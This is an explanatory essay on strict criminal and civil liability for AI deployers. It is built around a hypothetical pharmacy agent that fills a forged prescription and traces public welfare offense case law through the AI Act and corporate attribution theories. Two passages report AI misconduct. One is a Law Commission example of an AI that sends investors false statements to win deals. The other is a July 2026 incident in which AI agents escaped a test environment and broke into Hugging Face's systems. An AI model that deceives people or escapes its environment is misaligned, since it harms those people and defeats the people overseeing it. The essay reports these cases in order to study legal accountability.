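# Should AI deployers bear strict liability for their systems' rule violations?

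## When an AI system breaks a rule and nobody meant it to

Strict liability is legal responsibility without proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. For most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both what the accused did and what the accused had in mind. Businesses now hand AI systems decisions that employees used to make, and some of those decisions break legal rules even though no one at the business chose the act or knew of it. Legal writers disagree about whether the deployer, the person or company that puts an AI system to use, should pay a penalty in such cases.

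Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) from a vendor. The agent reads prescriptions, checks them and releases medicines from a locked cabinet. Before launch, the chain tested it alongside its own pharmacists for months and found that it caught more known forgeries than they did. A man then presents a prescription on which he has forged a doctor's signature, and the agent accepts it and releases a box of strong painkillers. Selling that medicine without a genuine prescription is an offense. The police find the box unopened the next day, so nobody has been harmed. The forger has committed a separate crime, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, is guilty of the unlawful sale.

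### The usual test for a crime

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, explains the two parts that a crime normally has. The actus reus is the forbidden act or omission. The mens rea is the accompanying mental state, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it). At the pharmacy, the forbidden event is easy to identify, but it is hard to find anyone who had the mental state.

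The agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, as *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, points out. The vendor did not sell the medicine or know of the sale. A prosecutor might try to charge the vendor as an accomplice, but according to Just Security, aiding a crime under American law requires an intentional step to further it, taken with the purpose of seeing it succeed. The vendor supplied a tool for lawful dispensing and would much rather the agent had refused the sale.

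A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute a person's mental state to it. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, compares two ways of doing so. American courts hold a corporation responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, while English courts ask whether the person who acted was a senior manager using his or her authority. Both methods require a person with a guilty mind, a point *Operational Agency* (2026) also makes about the American doctrine, but no employee at the pharmacy even saw the prescription.

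The Law Commission works through a similar case. A company lets an AI system write to investors without human review, and the system sends false statements because it has adapted to what wins more agreements. The relevant offense requires that the company made the statements knowingly or recklessly. Knowledge is hard to show when nobody read the messages. A case based on recklessness is more promising, but it fails if the company did not foresee the risk or had good reason to think it remote.

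The pharmacy chain is in an even stronger position. It surely knew that its agent would someday miss a forgery, as pharmacists do. But knowing that some errors will happen is different from knowing about this sale, and taking the risk hardly looks unreasonable when the agent outperforms the staff. A chain that had skipped the tests could not show that its agent did so, and a recklessness charge against it might well succeed.

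Prosecutors faced this problem after an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Operational Agency* recounts that they found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the human safety driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. This was one charging decision, and no court ruled on the company's liability. It also depended on there being a distracted driver to charge, and the pharmacy has no equivalent person.

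*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes such cases as a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machine conduct that the makers cannot foresee. The word "gap" suggests that it should be filled. The Law Commission is more cautious, noting that plenty of harm already occurs for which nobody is criminally responsible, and that whether a particular gap is tolerable depends on the purpose of criminal liability.

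### Liability without a guilty mind

Lawmakers can close the gap by removing the mental element from the offense, as English law did for pharmacists long before AI. In *Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v Storkwain* (1986), a pharmacist had supplied prescription drugs on forged prescriptions, believing them genuine. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, upheld the conviction. The judges concluded that Parliament had deliberately left a mental state out of the section on prescription sales, because some other sections of the Medicines Act 1968 mentioned one. In the lower court, Mr Justice Farquharson had reasoned more practically that pharmacists are in a position to put illicit drugs on the market, so Parliament might well make them "more strictly accountable".

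On that reading, the chain's ignorance would not be a defence. British regulations have since added an exception for a pharmacist who uses all due diligence and reasonably believes that a forged prescription is genuine. But the exception depends on what the pharmacist believed, and in the AI case no pharmacist believed anything about the prescription. It is unclear whether a court would apply the exception to a well-tested agent.

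The wording of an offense can also determine who can commit it. LCCSA's *R v Elizabeth Lee (2010)*, a note from a London solicitors' association, describes a case about misleading medicine labels in which the Court of Appeal held that only the person carrying on the pharmacy business could be guilty, not the pharmacist it employed. If the legislature had drafted the sales offense the same way, only the chain could be guilty of it.

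*Storkwain* is an example of strict liability. The state must prove the forbidden act, but not the accused's state of mind or even carelessness. Taking care is no defense unless the statute makes it one. If the statute provides a due diligence defense, the state still has to prove only the act, but the accused can avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable care. The chain's test results could win its case under that rule, but under plain strict liability they could at most reduce the penalty.

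Absolute liability is the Canadian and Australian term for liability without fault that allows no defense of reasonable care or reasonable mistake. Canadian lawyers reserve "strict liability" for offenses that allow a due diligence defense, so a careful company may be acquitted under "strict liability" in one country and convicted under it in another. English usage is also loose. Le Fevre (2022) notes in *White Collar Crime* that lawyers often use "strict" and "absolute" interchangeably.

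Vicarious liability, unlike strict liability, makes one person liable for what another did, as an employer may be for an employee. A business can face both at once, when an employee commits a strict liability offense and the employer pays the fine. In the pharmacy case, strict liability means a prosecutor need not prove a guilty mind, but the prosecutor must still explain why the software's release of medicine was a sale by the chain. Ordinary vicarious liability cannot explain this, because it requires that another person did the act.

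### Penalties for violations and damages for harm

The chain's potential losses depend on the type of proceeding. A criminal conviction condemns it publicly and, as Slabe observes, can lead a court to put the company on probation or require it to withdraw a model. A public authority can impose or claim an administrative fine, or civil penalty, without a conviction. The Law Commission has urged regulators to use such penalties for minor breaches, and in Local Government Lawyer's *Scrap low-level criminal offences in regulatory fields, says Law Commission*, the commissioner Jeremy Horder calls them "quicker and cheaper". A Colorado law on automated decisions, in force from January 1, 2027, also uses civil penalties. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per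 violation. Civil damages, by contrast, go to the person harmed.

A violation alone can lead to a conviction or a fine, but damages require an injury. The chain's violation was complete when the box left the cabinet. Nobody took the painkillers, so nobody has a claim for damages, and the most the chain could owe is a penalty to the state.

Even a real victim may not want to sue. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. The partnership may have satisfied both companies, but it could not settle whether OpenAI owed anything to the public.

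Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability concerns damages in tort, the law under which injured people claim compensation. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI with blasting or keeping a tiger, where the person who creates the danger must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that current law requires provable negligence. According to the notice of a talk at Harvard (2026), he would also add compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. His scheme is aimed at developers and begins with an injury. The pharmacy chain builds no frontier models and has hurt no one, so the scheme doesn't settle what to do about the forged prescription.

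*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, extends the idea to criminal law. It proposes treating whatever an AI system does as the deployer's own act and, where a crime requires intent, asking whether the AI had it. A commenter replied that a dog's owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten someone on purpose. This is a good objection for crimes of intent, since a conviction implies that the accused meant to do wrong. It is weaker for an offense like the pharmacy's, where a conviction implies only that the sale took place and the court does not need to invent an intention for the chain or its software.

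### Deployer, developer and user

The developer is the company that builds or trains the AI system, which here is the vendor. The deployer is the chain. A user is anyone who gives the system instructions or works with its output, such as an employee who types in a query. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction but calls the developer a "provider". Article 3 of the Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity.

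The Act's first draft had "user" where the final text has "deployer". Yesiltuna (2026) traces the change to the European Parliament. One argument there was that AI practitioners already used the term "deployer" and that "user" would clash with other laws. A parliamentary committee also pointed out that in health care a doctor and a patient have quite different relationships to the same system. The distinction matters when reading the literature because some of the people Krook calls users, those who set an agent to work for their own ends, are deployers in the sense used here.

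One company can fill two of these roles. Suppose the chain retrains the vendor's agent on its own prescription records and puts its own name on the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes a provider. *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*, a guide from the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that a company that modifies a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026 because it was running models it had built.

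The chain would still be liable as deployer for the forged prescription, because its use of the agent led to the sale. Its second role matters when it tries to shift the blame. If the retraining made the agent worse at spotting copied signatures, the chain cannot blame the vendor. If the flaw was in the vendor's original model, strict liability holds the chain responsible for a flaw it may have had no way to detect. The Law Commission describes the same difficulty for a health care provider that could stop using a medical diagnosis system at any moment but may have had little control over its design. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that Colorado's new law addresses this through comparative fault, which divides liability between developer and deployer according to blame. But that method requires a finding of fault, which strict liability does not.

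### What is in dispute

Almost everyone agrees that the state may punish a chain that knew its agent was faulty and ran it anyway. The dispute is over whether the state should also penalize a careful chain solely on proof that its system broke the rule. Krook would impose strict liability on users for risks that are common knowledge, and on developers for public harm and systemic risks. Slabe would accept it for regulatory failures such as a missed reporting deadline, but would not convict a company of a serious offense if it could prove that it had taken all reasonable care. They disagree partly about which rules and penalties strict liability should cover.

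Four questions decide the matter.

1. What counts as a violation? Legislatures wrote most rules for people who sell, drive or make statements, and a court must be able to say that the deployer did the forbidden thing when only its software acted.
2. Does deploying AI fit the legal category? Courts accept strict criminal liability mainly for public welfare offenses, regulatory crimes that usually carry light punishment and protect the public from widespread danger. A pharmacy is an easy case. A company that uses an agent to answer its mail may not be.
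3. Would the rule deter? The threat of a penalty might push the chain to test its agent harder. If the chain already does everything worthwhile, the penalty might only add to its costs, or send it back to human staff who miss more forgeries.
4. Is it fair? The chain would pay, and perhaps carry a conviction, for a sale that it had taken more trouble to prevent than most pharmacies do.

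## How courts came to accept crimes without a guilty mind

Public welfare offenses arose in the nineteenth century because inspectors could find watered milk or doctored tobacco in a shop but could seldom prove that the shopkeeper knew about it. Legislatures did not plan a new class of crime, but they passed statutes that forbade an act without mentioning a guilty mind, and judges had to decide what the omission meant. Sometimes judges convicted without proof of a guilty mind, and sometimes they read that requirement into the statute. Their reasons for choosing are the closest thing the law has to a test of when a court may convict a business that meant no harm.

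### Tobacco, liquor and milk

As late as 1814, an English court held that a seller of impure food committed a crime only if he knew of the impurity. But in *R v Woodrow* (1846), the Court of Exchequer held a retailer liable to a penalty of £200, several years' wages for a farm laborer, after excise officers found adulterated tobacco in his possession. He did not know of the adulteration and had no cause to suspect it, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). A 1968 House of Lords judgment, excerpted by vLex, quotes the statute as applying to every retailer who should "receive or take into or have in his possession" the forbidden tobacco. The statute did not mention knowledge.

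Baron Parke, one of the judges, admitted that an innocent man might suffer under this rule, but blamed the man's own lack of care, since a dealer could examine his tobacco or insist on a warranty from the supplier. He thought the public would be worse off if officers had to prove knowledge in every case, because "they would be very seldom able to do so". Parke mixed two arguments, that the dealer could have avoided the offence and that the prosecutor could not otherwise win. Later judges used both. When a dealer has examined his tobacco and still missed the adulteration, only the prosecutor's difficulty is left to justify the penalty.

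American courts also began to convict sellers who did not know the facts that made their sales illegal. A Connecticut court decided in 1849 that a tavernkeeper was guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the man was one, and from 1864 Massachusetts courts applied the same rule to sellers of adulterated milk. In England, a court in 1866 held a quarry owner liable for refuse that his workmen had dumped in a river, although he took no active part in the business and did not know about the dumping. The US Supreme Court later attributed the trend to industrialization, explaining that powerful machines, fast traffic, crowded cities and goods sold far from where they were made had created many more ways for a careless business to hurt strangers.

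### Sayre's two tests

The American law professor Francis Sayre (1933) gave these crimes their name in *Public Welfare Offenses*, where he sorted a large number of decisions into eight groups: illegal sales of liquor, sales of impure food or drugs, sales of misbranded goods, narcotics violations, criminal nuisances, breaches of traffic regulations, breaches of motor vehicle laws, and breaches of general regulations for safety, health or well-being. *Punishment without culpability* reports that he saw in these decisions a shift in criminal law's focus from individual guilt to prevention. He also thought the lower courts had too many petty cases to inquire into each defendant's state of mind.

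Sayre proposed that judges consider the character of the offense and the size of the penalty, rather than drop the requirement of a guilty mind wherever a statute did not mention one.

He used "character" to mean the law's main purpose. Every criminal statute helps both to single out wrongdoers and to keep social life in order, but one purpose usually dominates. If the legislature mainly wanted to identify bad actors and punish or correct them, the prosecution should have to prove mens rea. If it mainly wanted a regulation to work and used the penalty to that end, proof of the violation could be enough.

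Sayre held that when the punishment is serious, above all when it is imprisonment, the accused has too much at stake to be convicted without a guilty mind. He also wrote that substantial punishment of morally innocent people would offend the community so much that the law would defeat its own enforcement.

The character test is much harder to apply than the penalty test, which only requires looking up a maximum sentence. A law against selling narcotics without the right paperwork both supervises the drug trade and catches drug dealers, and a judge can choose whichever description suits the result. Singer (1989) argues that the phrase "public welfare offenses" is misleading at best, because public welfare is the reason for every criminal law.

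### Narcotics and misbranded drugs

The US Supreme Court had faced the problem eleven years before Sayre wrote, in *United States v. Balint* (1922). Prosecutors charged Balint and others with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaf without the written order form that the Narcotic Act of 1914 required, an offense punishable by up to five years in prison. The defendants argued that the indictment was defective because it did not allege that they knew what the drugs were. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, so it reached the Supreme Court without a trial or a sentence.

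The Court reinstated the charge. Chief Justice Taft accepted that the common law had generally required knowledge for every crime, but he found an exception for regulatory laws aimed more at "some social betterment" than at punishing the offender. He cited *Woodrow* as an example from tax collection, which was apt because the Narcotic Act was formally a tax law. In his account, Congress had weighed the injustice of penalizing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and chosen to protect the buyers. He added that a seller can find out what he is selling, and that knowledge is hard to prove.

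Taft's reasoning depends heavily on an inference. He pointed to no debate in which Congress weighed sellers against buyers, but inferred that it had done so from the statute's purpose, which he thought requiring knowledge would obstruct. Thirty years later the Supreme Court recognized that this kind of argument is circular, because requiring intent obstructs the purpose of any statute if one assumes from the start that the purpose was to convict without it.

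The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) extended the risk from the business to the person running it. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company with two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug, all misdemeanors. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. Congress had given dealers one defense, a signed guaranty from the supplier that the goods complied with the law, but Buffalo Pharmacal had no guaranty. Baron Parke had recommended much the same precaution to tobacco dealers.

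The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that laws of this type place the risk on a person who may be otherwise innocent but who stands "in responsible relation to a public danger". He admitted that this could cause hardship, but said Congress had preferred to place it on people who could at least learn the rules before joining the trade rather than on a helpless public. He also worried about making only companies liable. A congressional committee had complained that some manufacturers treated the old penalties as a "license fee" for an illegitimate business.

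Frankfurter refused to say which employees stood in a responsible relation to a violation, leaving that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy, dissenting, thought a criminal statute must not leave that question to their discretion. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments, much less took part in them, and the drafters of the 1938 Act had written a clause making officers liable and then deleted it. Murphy believed that guilt was personal and that only an unmistakable instruction from Congress could make a man guilty because of his job.

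### Why theft is different

If a statute's silence were enough to remove mens rea, nearly any federal crime could lose it. The government relied on such silence in prosecuting a man named Morissette, who sold fruit in summer and scrap iron in winter. In December 1948 he went deer hunting on a practice bombing range in Michigan but got no deer. To cover the cost of the trip, he hauled away three tons of spent bomb casings that had been rusting in heaps, some for at least four years. He flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84, all in daylight. When investigators came, he immediately told them he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge would not let his lawyer argue this to the jury. Morissette was convicted, and the judge sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine.

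An appeals court upheld the conviction because Congress had not mentioned criminal intent in the part of the statute about knowingly converting government property (wrongly treating it as one's own). The court relied on *Balint* and a companion case. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice Jackson's opinion depends on what a legislature's silence about intent means for different kinds of crime.

Theft was a crime long before legislatures wrote criminal statutes, and state courts had consistently required intent for it. Jackson reasoned that when Congress copies such a crime into a statute, it adopts the meaning courts have already given the words, including the requirement of a guilty mind. Intent is therefore still required even if the statute doesn't mention it. The duty to obtain a narcotics order form has no such history, so a court has only the statute to go on and can reasonably conclude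 from the same silence that intent isn't required.

Jackson also thought theft was a different kind of crime. It makes a whole community feel insecure and demand retribution, the penalty is high, and a conviction brands the defendant as a thief. None of this depends on how Congress drafted the section, and Jackson refused to let judges remove the mens rea requirement from such crimes on their own initiative. A jury could still have disbelieved Morissette and convicted him, but the judge had to let it consider what he believed. Nor did the decision give Morissette a right to the scrap. Good faith is generally no defense to a civil claim for conversion, and Jackson remarked that the trial judge's instructions might have been appropriate in a civil action.

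Jackson's account of the regulatory crimes became the standard description of the category. These crimes often consist of neglecting a duty, whereas the older crimes consist of attacking someone. Many violations injure nobody and only create a danger. The damage to the regulatory scheme is the same whatever the violator intended. An accused person who did not intend the violation could usually have prevented it with no more care than society might reasonably expect. The penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does no grave damage to the offender's reputation. Jackson declined to turn this description into a definition because the law was "neither settled nor static".

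### The supermarket president and the rats

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found a similar problem, including mouse droppings in the room where meat hung. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. By March the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food. The government charged the company and Park with five counts of holding food in a way that exposed it to contamination. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and lost, and the judge fined him $50 on each count. The maximum for a first offense was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

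Park argued that a man who runs 874 stores has to delegate. He had assigned sanitation to people he considered dependable, and after the second letter he learned that the vice president in charge of Baltimore was already dealing with the problem. He did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Park* (1975), upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Its reasoning is the basis of the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which an officer with the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct a violation can be personally guilty of it without having taken part in it or known of it. Chief Justice Burger described a duty to seek out and fix violations and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them.

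The duty does not extend to what is "objectively impossible". The government must show that the violation occurred, that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that he did not do so. If the officer claims that he was powerless, he must offer some evidence. The government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court took this defense from an earlier case against a warehouse company, so its origin does not confine it to individuals.

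A powerlessness defense is narrower than a due diligence defense, because an officer may have taken sensible precautions and still have had the power to take better ones. The majority showed in a footnote how narrow it might be, reasoning that even if nobody could control the daily state of 874 stores, a president might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

Park had not been especially careful, however. He had learned from the Philadelphia letter that his system was failing, and with one exception the same people were in charge of sanitation at Baltimore. The prosecutor stressed this at trial, and the Court approved the use of the letter to rebut Park's claim that he could rely on his subordinates. The case is therefore weaker authority for convicting a careful officer than some of its language suggests. Justice Stewart, in dissent, thought the majority had in effect adopted a negligence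 standard. He agreed with that standard but objected that the jury had never been given it. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict if Park had a "responsible relation to the situation", which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find him guilty if they thought he was guilty.

Brickey (1982) defends strict liability for corporate officers by arguing that agencies' enforcement practices soften it. The two letters and the second inspection in Park's case illustrate this. But an officer who depends on an agency's patience has less protection than one with a legal defense, because the agency can change its practice.

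### A rifle in the closet

In the US Supreme Court case *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government tried to bring a serious felony into the category. Police and federal agents had searched Staples's home and found an AR-15, a civilian rifle that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from the military version, and when agents tested the rifle, it fired several shots per pull. That made it a machine gun under the National Firearms Act, and Staples had not registered it. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he owned it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that Staples did not need to know this to be guilty, as long as he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, which exposed him to up to ten years in prison, and the judge sentenced him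 to five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

Closely following *Balint* and *Dotterweich*, the government argued that guns are dangerous, that everyone knows the law regulates them, and that an owner must therefore find out what kind of gun he has or risk conviction. The government also had a recent precedent in *United States v. Freed* (1971), in which the Court applied the same Act to hand grenades without requiring proof that the owner knew they were unregistered.

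Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, answered that danger and regulation alone do not put people on notice. Nobody is surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades is not innocent, but about half of American homes contained a gun, and in most states buying a rifle was a simple transaction. Cars are also dangerous and heavily regulated, and Thomas doubted that a court would read a statute silent on mens rea to allow prison for a driver whose car's emissions had risen above the limit between inspections. People can own such common objects in complete innocence, and a rule without mens rea would make criminals of those who had inherited a rifle and left it in the attic.

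Thomas found further support for this conclusion in the ten-year maximum sentence. He found that almost all the early cases had involved fines or short jail terms, and he included *Woodrow* because its penalty was only monetary. He also quoted Sayre's view that crimes punishable with prison ordinarily require a guilty intent. He came close to holding that a felony can never be a public welfare offense unless Congress clearly provides for it, but he left that question open. He instead treated the heavy penalty as one more reason to require knowledge where the conduct is traditionally lawful. Congress could still remove the requirement expressly.

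*Staples* also changes how one should read the earlier decisions. Thomas observed that "strict liability" is something of a misnomer for them, because the Court had always required the defendant to know that he was dealing with something dangerous. A seller in Balint's position had to know that he was selling drugs, but not that they were narcotics under the statute. A person who ships acid thinking it is distilled water would be innocent. On this reading, the American cases retain a small mental element, which is knowledge of the facts that should have prompted an inquiry.

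### The English cases

English judges reached a similar position through a presumption. In *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), the accused had a box and knew there was something in it, but said he did not know it was drugs. The House of Lords upheld his conviction, though the judges differed over how much he had to know. A few months later they heard the appeal of Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher who rented a farmhouse in Oxfordshire and let out its rooms, keeping one for herself. She lived in Oxford and visited occasionally to collect letters and rent. In June 1967 the police found cannabis at the farmhouse. The prosecution accepted that she had known nothing about it, but magistrates convicted her of being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking cannabis and fined her £25.

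In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the prosecution argued unusually frankly for liability without fault. Its counsel told the House of Lords that managers of premises take on a special occupation, and that the threat of conviction pushes the thoughtless ones to supervise their tenants. He accepted that any such law will catch some "luckless victim", but said this was better than letting offenders escape, and that a court can always discharge the innocent without punishment. Sweet's counsel replied that the law should convict people who can prevent the mischief, not someone whose own lawful acts become criminal only through what others do, when she has no effective control over them.

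The Lords quashed the conviction. They held that mens rea is an ingredient of every offense unless there is some reason to hold it unnecessary, and that a court should not call an offense "absolute" unless Parliament must have intended it. They used "absolute" to mean that an offense requires no mens rea, and ICLR, which publishes the law reports, still defines the word that way in its guide *mens rea and actus reus*. *Mens Rea essential element of statutory Offence* quotes Lord Reid's regret that courts had recently been looking only at the wording of an Act and the seriousness of the harm it was meant to prevent. He thought that every clearly unjust conviction damages public confidence in the law.

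The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, arranged these ideas into a test in *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney-General* (1985). Part of a temporary structure on a building site had collapsed, and the authorities charged the contractor and two of its staff with departing in a material way from the approved plans. The accused argued that the prosecution had to prove they knew the departure was material. The maximum penalty was three years in prison and a fine of HK$250,000. Lord Scarman set out five propositions:

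1. The law presumes that a crime requires mens rea.
2. The presumption is particularly strong for offenses that are "truly criminal" in character.
3. It applies to statutory offenses, and only clear words or a necessary implication can displace it.
4. It can give way only where the statute deals with a matter of social concern, such as public safety.
5. Even then it stands, unless strict liability would help the statute to achieve its aim by encouraging greater vigilance.

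The accused lost because unsafe building endangers the public and the threat of liability would make builders more careful about their plans. The fifth proposition has no clear counterpart in the American cases. Taft and Frankfurter assumed that the penalty would do some good, but under *Gammon* a court must be satisfied that it would. Lord Scarman reasoned, without asking for figures, that people who face strict liability will take more care.

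The year after, *Storkwain* showed how much could still depend on a statute's drafting. The Lords accepted the presumption from *Sweet v Parsley* but held that the contrast with other sections of the Medicines Act displaced it. Nobody had found the pharmacists dishonest or even careless, and the offense carried up to two years in prison. The facts were close to those Taft had reasoned about in *Balint*, with a trained seller, a dangerous drug and a defective document. The main difference is that the *Balint* defendants could discover the truth much more easily. They only had to know their own stock and ask for the official form, while a pharmacist has to detect a forgery.

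### What the cases have in common

No court has set out a complete set of conditions for a public welfare offense. Harry Blackmun, then an appeals judge, came closest in *Holdridge v. United States* (1960), where he turned Jackson's description in *Morissette* into five factors. *General Principles*, a chapter in a criminal law treatise, lists them and warns that courts do not apply them consistently. Still, six features recur in decisions where judges have accepted conviction without a guilty mind.

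1. The defendant chose to enter a regulated activity. Woodrow sold tobacco, Dotterweich shipped drugs and Park ran a food company. The US Supreme Court stressed in Park's case that he had taken on his position voluntarily. Morissette was out hunting, and Staples had a rifle at home.
2. The activity endangers the public, and people cannot easily protect themselves. A shopper cannot inspect a warehouse, and a patient cannot test a pill. *Woodrow* is an awkward fit, because Taft read it as a case about protecting the revenue.
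3. The defendant has notice that strict regulation is likely. Anyone who deals in narcotics or grenades should expect special rules and check them. The Supreme Court did not think the same of someone who owns an ordinary-looking rifle.
4. Violations are too many, or knowledge is too hard to prove, for the prosecution to establish intent each time. This was Baron Parke's point about the excise officers and Sayre's about the lower courts.
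5. The defendant is well placed to prevent the violation. Park could order the warehouses cleaned. Sweet had no say in what her tenants smoked while she was away, beyond choosing them and, in the end, evicting them.
6. The penalty is light and the conviction carries little stigma. A $50 fine for a dirty warehouse does not mark a man as a criminal in the way that a conviction for theft does.

The conditions support one another. It is fair to hold the defendant to notice because he chose the activity, and the light penalty makes it tolerable to convict him without proof of his state of mind. When one condition is missing, the justification depends more on the others.

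### Where the cases conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over the penalty. Sayre would have required a guilty mind for most crimes punishable with prison, and the Supreme Court leaned the same way in *Staples*. But *Balint*, on which the American line of cases rests, involved a maximum of five years, and the Court in *Staples* could only cite it as a contrary example. In *Gammon* the Privy Council found strict liability compatible with a possible three years in prison, since a legislature that wants to deter dangerous building may want a severe penalty for the same reason. An American court thus tends to treat a long sentence as evidence that the legislature meant to require a guilty mind, while an English court may treat it as evidence of how much the legislature wanted to prevent the act. Blackmun's position is unclear. In *Holdridge* he counted a small penalty in favor of strict liability,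 but in *Staples* he joined a dissent that would have put a ten-year felony in the same category.

Judges also differ over whether to consider the maximum sentence or the one the defendant received. Sweet won and Woodrow lost, although her £25 fine was far lighter than his £200 one. Staples received probation, but the Court based its reasoning on the ten years he could have served. The maximum is the better guide to what the legislature intended because it is set when the law passes, while the actual sentence often reflects a judge's sympathy for someone who meant no harm.

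The cases also conflict on how much weight to give the difficulty of proving knowledge. In *Balint*, the Court counted it as a reason to drop the knowledge requirement. In *Staples*, the government made the same argument about machine guns, and the Court replied that juries can infer knowledge from circumstances such as visible alterations to the gun. Juries could already draw such inferences when the Court decided *Balint* in 1922. The argument is stronger when there are thousands of trivial violations, as in the situation Sayre described, than when prosecutors bring a few serious cases.

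The hardest conflict is about defendants who took care. Jackson wrote that the accused is *usually* able to prevent the violation with reasonable effort. That is plausible for dairies and warehouses, but a court that convicts without asking about fault also convicts people who could not have prevented the violation. The cases treat these people differently. Woodrow and the pharmacists in *Storkwain* had no defense, while an American corporate officer may argue that he was powerless. In *Sweet v Parsley*, Lord Diplock would generally have read criminal statutes as not applying to someone who honestly and reasonably believed in facts that would make the act innocent. Counsel in that case also discussed a "half-way house" in which the state proves the act and the accused must then prove innocence. The Lords acquitted Sweet without relying on it, but the Supreme Court of Canada adopted a version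 in *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), which gives the accused a due diligence defense.

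## What counts as a violation when no person acted

In the cases that built the public welfare offense, judges argued about what the accused had to know, but it was usually clear who had committed the forbidden act. At the pharmacy chain, an AI agent released the painkillers without any employee taking part. Even under strict liability, a prosecutor must show that the chain did what the law forbids.

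### Why software does not break rules by itself

Laws impose duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. Cullen O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. He writes that telling AIs to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows to, because no law applies to them. So an AI agent can do what a statute forbids persons to do without violating the statute.

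*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) points out that in criminal law, even a strict liability offense requires a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, requires conduct that includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something the accused was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary acts. If an AI system has no mental states and cannot deliberate, it is unclear how anything it does could be voluntary in this sense.

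The pharmacy chain, however, is a legal person and does have duties. The act must still be linked to the chain, and how hard that is depends on the verb in the statute. The link is fairly easy to make for "sell", because the chain stocked the cabinet, installed the agent and took the money. Contract law already accepts sales of this kind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A court could reasonably hold that the chain sold the painkillers through its agent, much as a shop sells chocolate through a vending machine. It is harder to say that a company "made a statement" or "gained access to a computer" when its software chose the words or the target and its staff knew nothing about it.

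### Treating the agent's conduct as the company's

A company cannot physically act, so courts have long had to decide whose conduct counts as its own. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has written a series of articles on this problem. In *The Body Corporate*, he observes that breaking the law requires a body capable of acting, and a company's body has mostly been its employees. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he explains that employees' conduct is treated as the company's because the company controls them, benefits from what they do, and is best placed to correct them. He argues that control and benefit are equally good reasons to treat the conduct of a company's algorithms as the company's own.

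His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) turns this into a test. A company "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes civil or criminal harm, the company is liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee. The pharmacy chain would probably count as the employer because it decides what its agent may dispense and when to switch the agent off, and keeps the profit.

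Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they hand decisions to algorithms. Under a rule like the one in *Storkwain*, a pharmacy chain that keeps its pharmacists risks a conviction for every forged prescription they fill. If software cannot commit the offense on a company's behalf, a rival that replaces its pharmacists with AI agents escapes that risk, even if the agents fill more forged prescriptions.

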